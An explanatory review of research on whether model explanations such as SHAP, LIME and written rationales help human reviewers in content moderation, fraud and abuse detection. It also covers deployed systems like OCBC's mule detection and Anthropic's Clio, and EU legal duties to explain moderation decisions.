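Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) got better results in *BIASX* with explanations written as ordinary sentences. The explanations name the group a post targets and state the stereotype it implies. For a harmless post that looks toxic, such as one that swears about the weather, they give the reason it is harmless.

In the experiment, 454 crowdworkers each decided what to do with the same 30 posts. Twenty of the posts counted as hard because a fine-tuned classifier had misjudged them. One set of workers saw no explanation, a second saw only the name of the group a post targeted, a third saw full explanations from the language model GPT-3.5, and a fourth saw full explanations from the researchers.

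The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on hard toxic posts, 7.7 on hard harmless posts and 4.7 overall, and raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. The benefit of GPT-3.5's explanations is less clear. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 2.4 points on hard toxic posts, but they also give accuracies of 56.4% with GPT-3.5's explanations and 64.1% with their own. If all these figures use the same measure, GPT-3.5's explanations didn't help on those posts.

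Wrong explanations made people's judgments less accurate. GPT-3.5 described one subtly toxic post as harmless, and only 39.8% of the people who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

The gain from the researchers' explanations is probably an upper limit, because the researchers decided the correct answer before writing, and each explanation revealed it to participants. Participants still disagreed surprisingly often. Some may have had a different idea of toxicity, since politically liberal participants matched the researchers' labels more often than conservative ones did.

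Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested professionals. They recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings:

- Post only.
- Generic explanation: the post and the policy rule that it supposedly breaks.
- Structured explanation: the post with coloured phrases, each labelled with its role. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" is the target and "are parasites" is a dehumanising comparison.

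The order of the settings and the posts in each one varied between moderators. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, which is about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. Generic explanations had no measurable effect on speed. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either setting. But the correct answers came from crowdworkers, while on a real platform the moderators' own decisions would count as correct.

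The effect varied widely between moderators. With structured explanations, nine of the 25 became significantly faster and three became slower. Those three had all seen the structured explanations in their first round, when they were probably still getting used to unfamiliar posts. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the structured explanations, and 60% reported using them consistently, compared with 8% for the generic ones.

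Explanations from a classifier might not save moderators as much time. The structured explanations in the experiment came from human annotators, and Calabrese and colleagues deliberately added mistakes, so that 10% of the posts broke no rule and another 10% broke a rule but had a wrong explanation. The best model available to them scored only 53% on a measure that combines precision and recall, so they didn't use it. Current language models would probably do much better, but the experiment doesn't show how many errors moderators would tolerate before ignoring the explanations.

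Carvallo and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Explained*, also found a benefit from labels that describe the message. They tested 100 participants across seven settings, which included tags for the author's intent, tags for the targeted group, the model's probabilities and randomised versions of these aids. Tags for intent significantly improved accuracy, and participants who had them beat machine classifiers by 12.9%. That figure doesn't show how much the tags added, because people without help may also have beaten the classifiers.

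The explanations in these three experiments were about the message and the rule it might break, which is closer to what a reviewer has to decide. None of the experiments tested an explanation of why a classifier gave a particular score.

### Ratings of explanations

Ratings are much easier to collect than decisions. Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, had eight people rate explanations of 100 hate speech classifications. They saw each case in four versions: BERT's label alone, an explanation from a GPT model, a GPT explanation that took BERT's label into account, and one that also used SHAP scores. They rated all the GPT explanations above the label alone. But when the classification was wrong, their trust was 96% to 98% as high as when it was right.

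Aziz also concludes that people couldn't tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, because their ratings of faithfulness barely correlated with the true values. But these supposed true values came from words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. Those words show what people find relevant, not what BERT relied on, so the values measure something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The finding about trust doesn't have this problem, but the study had only eight participants.

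In *Explain the Flag* (2026), the 18 raters gave lower marks to explanations that justified a wrong classification, even fluent ones. They had helped to build the test set, so they had probably formed their own view of what counted as hate speech. This may explain why the result differs from Aziz's. Someone who is still undecided may take a fluent explanation as evidence because they have no verdict of their own to compare it with.

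### Alert review with tabular data

No experiment described so far gave professional moderators SHAP scores from a fine-tuned text classifier. The closest experiments use tabular data, in which each case is a row of values such as a customer's age or the amount of a payment. Explanations might help reviewers more with tabular data than with chat messages, because a reviewer can read a short message in full but can't easily weigh 50 columns at once.

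*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports two experiments with 159 participants in total, mostly students with some knowledge of machine learning. In the first, 102 students judged whether a model had correctly classified people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw ten cases with the model's confidence, and then saw each one again with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it.

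This is more informative than most null results, because Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter. The test ruled out a change of five points or more. But participants had already answered each case once and may have been reluctant to change their minds. In the second experiment, 57 people saw some cases with SHAP and others without, which avoided this problem. It also found no significant effect, but its results were much less precise and are compatible with SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer or more than doubling them.

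SHAP values did change how people reasoned. In the second experiment, participants judged whether a model was right about which pupils would pass mathematics. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. Reflecting on the first experiment, participants wrote that they took an intuitive explanation as a sign that the model was right and a counter-intuitive one as a reason to discount its confidence. Judging the model by how plausible its explanation looked apparently did little to help them tell correct alerts from false ones.

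### Card fraud, with tabular data again

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed real card payments from an online shop. The payments were ones the deployed model was uncertain about, and half were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees.

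Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions, with the same analysts and new payments. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one with randomly chosen features and one with features that couldn't matter, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

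They measured decisions by their cost to the shop as well. An approved fraud costs the shop three times the payment, through refunds, lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud. A legitimate payment that an analyst declines costs about 0.8 times its value, because some customers pay another way and most come back. Under their assumptions, the percentage of revenue lost is

regret = (3F + 0.8D) / 4L

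where F is the value of the approved frauds, D is the value of the legitimate payments that analysts declined, and L is the value of all legitimate payments. (The 4 counts each approved payment once, plus three times its value in expected future business.)

| Shown to the analysts | Correct, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Correct, 2024 | Regret, 2024 | Seconds, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
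| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues, seeing the score made analysts faster but lowered their accuracy to about chance. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the loss, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, and no explanation made analysts as accurate as they were with the data alone. The stages always came in the same order, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the results.

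In the 2024 experiment, explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness, including regret, compared with the score alone. The real explanations did no better than the placebos. Analysts also took about 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP than with the score alone. These times include a penalty of 600 seconds for each case passed to a senior colleague, which accounts for about 6 of the 16 seconds. The order of presentation may again explain part of the rest, because analysts saw SHAP before the other explanations and saw the placebos last, when they could have learned to ignore unhelpful features.

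Accuracy would have been a poor measure of the value of these decisions. With a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any of the seven conditions. But if fraudulent and legitimate payments had the same average value, that analyst's regret would be about 13%, worse than in any of those conditions. Accuracy is also a poor measure for a moderation team when violations are rare, or when a missed threat does far more harm than a needless check.

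Real explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the data alone and 24% with the score, and real explanations raised the latter figure by more than ten percentage points. With the placebos, confidence stayed near the level for the score alone. The analysts could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that three analysts is a very small group, but no others were available.

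### Eight definitions of Shapley values

Each of these studies used at most one version of SHAP. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked whether another version would help reviewers more. Their April 2026 audit, which also uses tabular data, covers 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, across five datasets on health, credit, income and card fraud.

The eight versions use the same Shapley formula but differ in what they substitute for a hidden feature. To keep everything else equal, the researchers trained neural networks to produce each version's values and displayed them all in the same format, with the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether each case was a risk and reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear. In a control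 condition, they saw no explanation.

The results are odds ratios, in which 1 means no difference and 1.5 would raise a 50% chance to 60%. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, while those for clarity are relative to the average across participants' ratings.

| Version | What replaces a hidden feature | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
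| Mean baseline | The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | Any value in the feature's range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from another case | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | Values that would lead to a target prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
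| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. For the joint-marginal version, which did best, the standard error allows an odds ratio of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right on 70% of cases without an explanation, they would be right on 65% to 80% with one. The quality of the model's score mattered much more. The further the score was from the truth, the less likely people were to decide correctly (odds ratio 0.19).

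Confidence rose clearly with the mean baseline, conditional and counterfactual versions, and probably with the filtered conditional one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", which overstates this a little, since the effects of the other four versions could be due to chance. They see higher confidence with unchanged accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias. It is a warning sign, but they did not report whether people accepted more wrong scores when they saw an explanation, which would have measured the bias directly. Carton and colleagues did report this for the toxicity model.

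The conditional version raised confidence most, but it is also one of the less faithful to the model. It fills gaps with values that fit the visible ones, so a feature the model ignores can get credit because it usually occurs with one the model uses. Such an explanation may well match an expert's sense of how the world works, which could make it convincing for reasons unrelated to the model. The audit didn't test whether this caused the rise in confidence.

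### Faithfulness metrics and usefulness

The audit also checked whether the usual metrics predict what people think of an explanation. One metric, a deletion test, recorded how fast the model's confidence fell. Others measured how stable the attributions were under small changes to the input and how strongly they concentrated on a few features.

None of the standard metrics predicted higher clarity or confidence after controlling for case difficulty and participant experience. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the most confusing of the eight. The filtered conditional version did best on three other metrics and was the second most confusing.

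These results concern clarity and confidence, which are poor substitutes for good decisions. A metric that fails to predict them could still predict accuracy. But because no version changed accuracy reliably, the audit had little chance of finding a link between any metric and accuracy. Its advice to use such metrics for checking explanations, not for measuring their value to reviewers, still seems sound. The researchers caution that results may differ for language, where words carry meaning in a way that table columns don't.

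Three of these tabular studies, the two fraud experiments and the audit, are also not independent. They share authors from Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, and the two experiments used the same three analysts. Feedzai would presumably have preferred to find a benefit, which makes the results more credible, but other teams should repeat the studies elsewhere.

### What 33 studies found together

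*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people did classification tasks with known correct answers. The studies covered several types of data and explanation.

The results are standardised differences, which express a change in accuracy relative to how much accuracy varies between people. An AI prediction with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the prediction alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If reviewers' accuracies had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, these effects would be about 6 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit in the first comparison therefore seems to come from the prediction.

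Even the one point may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Typical problems were unclear randomisation and removing participants after the experiment had started.

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
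| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The estimated effect is larger in lower-quality studies. In the studies with a low risk of bias, it isn't distinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Only four of the 33 studies received the worst rating, so the estimate for that group is rough. But the trend is consistent with the fraud experiments from 2021 to 2024, in which an apparent benefit disappeared under a stricter design.

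The type of explanation made no significant difference. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07, and counterfactual explanations −0.02. Chance would explain about half of the variation between results, so the average may combine real successes and failures. Most of the rest of the variation came from five unusual results, and removing them hardly changed the average.

Haag's meta-analysis left out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, since practice in one condition can carry over to the next. Calabrese and colleagues, the fraud experiments and the audit all used such designs, so their results and the meta-analysis are largely separate evidence. In both, explanations of a model's output added little to accuracy.

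### Why a faithful explanation may not help

Suppose a harassment classifier flags two messages, "I'll kill you after school" and "I'd kill for a pizza", mainly because of the word "kill". A faithful method highlights "kill" in both. Deleting the word removes both flags, so the explanations would score very well on a comprehensiveness test. But the highlights are the same for the correct flag and the false alarm, so the reviewer still has to read the messages to tell them apart, just as they would without highlights.

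A faithful attribution shows what moved the score, not whether the flag is right, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that explanations of correct flags usually look different from explanations of false alarms. Even a small difference between them would not be worth much. Let 60% of flags be correct, and suppose that one insulting word dominates the explanation in 70% of correct flags and 65% of false alarms. When a reviewer sees such an explanation, the probability that the flag is correct becomes

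(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.65) ≈ 0.62

The explanation raises the probability from 60% to 62%, so a reviewer who felt much surer after seeing the insult highlighted would be overconfident, as some participants in the audit may have been.

Explanations can still help in two situations. In a long document, highlights may lead a reviewer to a passage that a quick reading would miss, although the crowdworkers who saw highlights without a prediction missed more toxic comments. An explanation can also expose a shortcut such as "finna", but only if the reviewer recognises the cue as irrelevant. A reviewer who shares the classifier's mistaken association would find the explanation reassuring.

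Explanations of the message, like those from Zhang and Calabrese and their colleagues, don't have this limitation, because they address the question the reviewer has to answer. They can be useful without being faithful to any classifier. But they work like advice, and wrong advice can lead people to a worse decision than no advice.

A team could test whether its SHAP highlights are worth showing by using flags from its own queue that senior staff have already judged. For each flag, software would randomly show the reviewer the score alone, the score with SHAP highlights, or the score with highlights on random words. The team would mainly measure how often reviewers uphold a false alarm or dismiss a correct flag, weighted by how serious each mistake is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of false alarms upheld from 40% to 30%, it would need about 350 false alarms in each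 condition, or more if a few reviewers made most of the decisions.

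## How review teams use explanations in practice

Experiments with reviewers usually record one decision per case. On a working team, a flagged case goes through several steps, and an explanation can affect more than one of them.

### From an alert to a closed account

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week for signs that a customer is a money mule, someone whose account passes on the proceeds of fraud. Its analysts can investigate only about 100 of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a process that, in outline, would also fit a moderation team:

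1. Alert: software ranks the cases and passes on those with a probability above 0.8.
2. Triage: an analyst looks at each alert briefly and decides whether it needs a full investigation.
3. Inquiry: the analyst examines the evidence, such as payments, messages or linked accounts.
4. Decision: the analyst clears the person, keeps watching the account, or takes action. On a platform, this could be a warning, a restriction or the closure of the account.
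5. Feedback: the outcome becomes a label for retraining the model.

Anthropic's investigators follow a similar sequence when they look into misuse of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they also try to identify who is behind an account, and they use their findings to improve the company's classifiers.

Review teams usually first use explanations at triage. A misleading explanation can make a real offender look harmless, and the team may then close the case without examining the evidence. It can also make an innocent person look guilty. An inquiry can still correct that mistake, though the analyst may start out trying to confirm the suspicion. Teams may use explanations again when a reviewer records the reasons for a decision or when the person affected asks for those reasons.

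### Money mules and slow SHAP charts

OCBC's model consists of decision trees that use 280 features of a customer, such as the number of people who sent money in the last 180 days. An early version of the tool showed analysts the probability and a SHAP chart, with a bar for each important feature. Analysts found the charts slow to read and had to know how the team had defined each feature.

The team therefore added a language model that receives the ten features with the largest SHAP values and writes a short summary. Instead of a bar of +0.34 for the feature "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", an analyst might read "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". Analysts said the summaries helped them quickly judge whether an alert was plausible and notice warning signs they don't usually monitor.

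These comments are good evidence that the charts suited this team badly and that its analysts preferred the summaries, but they don't show that the summaries led to better decisions. Zhang and colleagues report that analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. But the new system changed both the model and the explanations, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

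The 89% also depends on the analysts' verdicts. Before deciding, they read a summary of why each customer looked like a mule, so a more persuasive summary could raise the figure even if the customers were the same. Mistaken confirmations would then become training labels. The bank could test for this by hiding the summaries for a random half of its alerts and having a second analyst judge every case without summaries.

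### An explanation of an explanation

A written summary adds a second source of error, because it may misreport SHAP values that may already misrepresent the model. Suppose the SHAP values identify the main reason for an alert 80% of the time, and the summary reports them correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps are right for 72% of alerts.

To measure errors of the second kind, the bank's team had three language models summarise 20 alerts. Evaluators who didn't know which model had written a summary rated its factual accuracy from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 4.20, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 3.65 and Google's Gemma 3 2.55. The most common errors were exaggerated SHAP values, some of them ten times too large, and misreadings of the ratio between incoming and outgoing money. The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the fastest.

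All 20 customers were confirmed mules, so this test doesn't show how the summaries describe false alarms. The prompt is a reason for concern because it has instructions to find "potential suspicious patterns or red flags" that explain the score, but none to look for reasons to doubt the alert, although some of the ten features may have lowered the score.

One published summary describes an "entity" that has existed for over 32 years and suggests that someone may be misusing "established accounts". The model's most important feature overall is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the 32 years may be the customer's age rather than the account's. The analyst confirmed that the customer was a mule, so the alert was apparently correct despite the possible error in its explanation.

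People can misread SHAP values too. Zhang and colleagues report that low activity and small incoming payments consistently lower SHAP values, which by their own key means lower risk. Yet they conclude that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule than busy ones.

Software could compare the names, numbers and signs in a summary with the SHAP values and catch many of these errors, but not errors in the SHAP values themselves. The bank instructs its language model to mention only the ten features, has experts review summaries periodically, and leaves the final decision to analysts. Zhang and colleagues accept that some misleading summaries will still get through. They also cite a survey in which more than 90% of non-experts found such summaries convincing, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

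### SHAP factors beside rule hits

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike looks for intruders who misuse its own platform, for example by logging in with a stolen account and switching off a customer's alarms. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives investigators two kinds of explanation.

The first kind of explanation comes from rules. Investigators ranked risk factors from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad", and a formula uses the factors present in an event to calculate a risk score for each data source. The screen lists those factors. In one example, a user had performed a suspicious action three times, used a suspicious browser, and appeared in a security ticket that named a known attacker.

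The second score comes from an anomaly detector, which splits the data at random and measures how few splits it takes to separate an event from the rest. SHAP shows the ten features that contributed most to this score.

The list of rule hits is faithful to its part of the system by construction, because the hits are the formula's actual inputs. The SHAP chart explains only the anomaly score, which the system combines with five other scores. The final risk is

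R = N / (1 + W(1 − A))

where A is the anomaly score, W is a weight, and N is a weighted sum of all six scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If N is 0.8 and W is 1, then raising A from 0.5 to 0.9 raises R from 0.53 to 0.73, even before counting A's share of N. An investigator can't tell from the chart how much a feature changed the final risk.

The explanations were most clearly useful for repairing the system. During a trial, investigators noticed that the same factors kept appearing in false alarms. Some factors had registered when they shouldn't have, and the team corrected the data or gave other factors less weight. Explanations can help with repairs even if some are wrong, because a team can check whether false alarms fall afterward. However, Drew and colleagues don't report false alarm rates before and after their repairs.

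Over five months, investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the new system (13%) and 71 of 1,925 from the older rules (3.7%). Like the bank's comparison, this one compares two detectors and doesn't test the explanations. Drew and colleagues write that the explanations often show why an alert is right or wrong, but they didn't measure this. In most controlled experiments, explanations improved accuracy little or not at all.

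### What carries over to text

Both systems score tabular features, so some of these lessons apply only partly to a fine-tuned text classifier. A reviewer doesn't need a list of definitions to understand "What school do you go to" with "school" highlighted, and the complaint about slow charts probably matters less for single messages. Slowness could easily become a problem again when a reviewer has to judge a user with 200 highlighted messages, and the team would then be tempted to use a written summary.

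Summaries of text attributions may be riskier than the bank's summaries. Software can compute SHAP values exactly for decision trees but usually has to estimate them for text. A language model that sees the message can also give its own reason for the flag. Even with correct attributions for the harassment classifier that learned "finna" as a shortcut, it might write that a slur in the message caused the flag, which would hide the shortcut the attributions had revealed.

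Rule hits are easier to adapt to text. A screen could show the rule behind a user's flag and any earlier warnings, and reviewers can check both without knowing how the classifier works. Looking for words that recur in false alarms should also work, as long as the team then tests those words with counterfactual edits.

### Clusters of conversations in Clio

Anthropic has published a detailed first-hand account of embedding clusters in this kind of work. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that finds patterns in conversations with Claude:

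1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task that the user requested.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the vectors into a chosen number of clusters, so that each vector belongs to the nearest cluster centre.
4. A language model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy.
5. Analysts browse the clusters in a list or on a two-dimensional map, which they can colour by growth or by the scores of safety classifiers.

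Clio's embeddings represent summaries of conversations, so their positions don't come from a classifier trained to separate harmful messages from harmless ones. Clio also forms the clusters before it draws the map, so a false gap on the map can't create a cluster. But its clustering method, k-means, always returns the number of clusters requested, even when no gaps separate them. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuum rather than a set of well-separated groups. Membership in a suspicious cluster is therefore a reason to read a conversation, but only weak evidence against its author.

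Anthropic uses clusters of conversations to find accounts to investigate. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, so a classifier scoring them one at a time would have had little to flag. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Other clusters led to a network of accounts that generated explicit role-play with the same complex prompt, and to accounts that resold access to Claude. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

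Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so a hit rate can't be calculated from these successes. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct topic category 94% of the time, but sorting by topic is easier than recognising abuse. Clio also can't find a single, rare case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

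Tamkin and colleagues also used the clusters to find errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. For each cluster, they compared the share of conversations the classifiers flagged with the average level of concern a Claude model assigned. The correlation was 0.71. Where the two measures differed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and descriptions of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had missed translations of sexually explicit texts.

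This is more useful to a team than a dot on a map because it identifies a kind of text that the classifier handles badly. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that CVs triggered flags because they contain personal information, which also occurs in attempts to track people. That explanation still needs testing, and removing addresses and telephone numbers from some CVs and rerunning the classifier would help. The researchers also treated Claude's ratings as correct, so some of the disagreements could be Claude's mistakes.

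When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. The version for general research removes small clusters and private details, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how attackers might extract private information from its output.

### Summaries that cite a user's messages

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a companion to Clio that examines one user at a time. A language model summarises each interaction, then combines the summaries into a report on the user that cites representative interactions. If the report suggests a violation, the reviewer goes on to read the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and may then issue a warning or a ban. The random sample is a useful safeguard because the model's citations could include only interactions that support its report.

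Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole users highly reliable but give no figures for them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes cases in which investigators used both systems, together with classifiers, to find and ban accounts.

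A reviewer can check these reports, such as one that a user ran a spam campaign, by reading the user's messages. The bank's summaries are harder to check because they describe the model's reasons. An analyst who examines the payments can find out whether the customer is a mule, but not whether the model relied on the features in the summary.

### Reasons for moderation decisions in the European Union

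A flagged person may also have a legal right to an explanation. Under Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a service that removes a user's content or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must normally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement has to cover:

- the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
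- any use of automated tools to detect the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term in question, and why the content breaks it
- the user's options for appeal

The statement must be precise enough for the user to appeal effectively. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints for at least six months and to have qualified staff supervise the answers. Under Article 23, platforms must suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content, but only after a warning.

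A list of highlighted words would not meet this duty. If a platform showed a user "What school do you go to" with "school" highlighted, the user would not learn which rule the message broke or why. An adequate statement might explain that the user asked someone which school they attend, that the platform's terms prohibit asking for personal information, and that software flagged the message before a moderator confirmed the violation. The main reasons come from the message and the rule, so the moderator can give them without attributions.

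### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring an explanation of the model. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For such decisions, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

It is less clear when moderation falls under these articles. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR* reports the board's view that removing content or suspending an account may count as a solely automated decision. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) objects that most moderation decisions that platforms make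 on their own initiative don't have significant enough effects to qualify.

A case would normally fall outside Article 22 if a reviewer makes a real decision, but it might not if the reviewer approves every flag. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. That case involved two separate companies, so it is uncertain whether the ruling applies to a platform's own reviewers.

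In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it gave her also suggested that her credit was very good, even though its assessment had led to the refusal.

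The Court held that the woman was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" effectively require faithfulness, although the Court didn't use that term. A list of highlighted words could help show which data a classifier used, but it would probably not be enough on its own because it doesn't show how the words led to the decision. If the attributions are unfaithful, the list may also contain the wrong words.

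Attributions also don't provide the kind of information the Court suggested. As the example with "street" and "school" showed, they can't show which edits would have removed the flag, but counterfactual edits can. For a user flagged under a count rule, the equivalent explanation would state how many messages passed the threshold and how many the rule requires.

A platform might object that offenders could use such information to avoid detection. The judgment deals with a related conflict, over trade secrets and other people's data. A company that wants to withhold information on those grounds must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.
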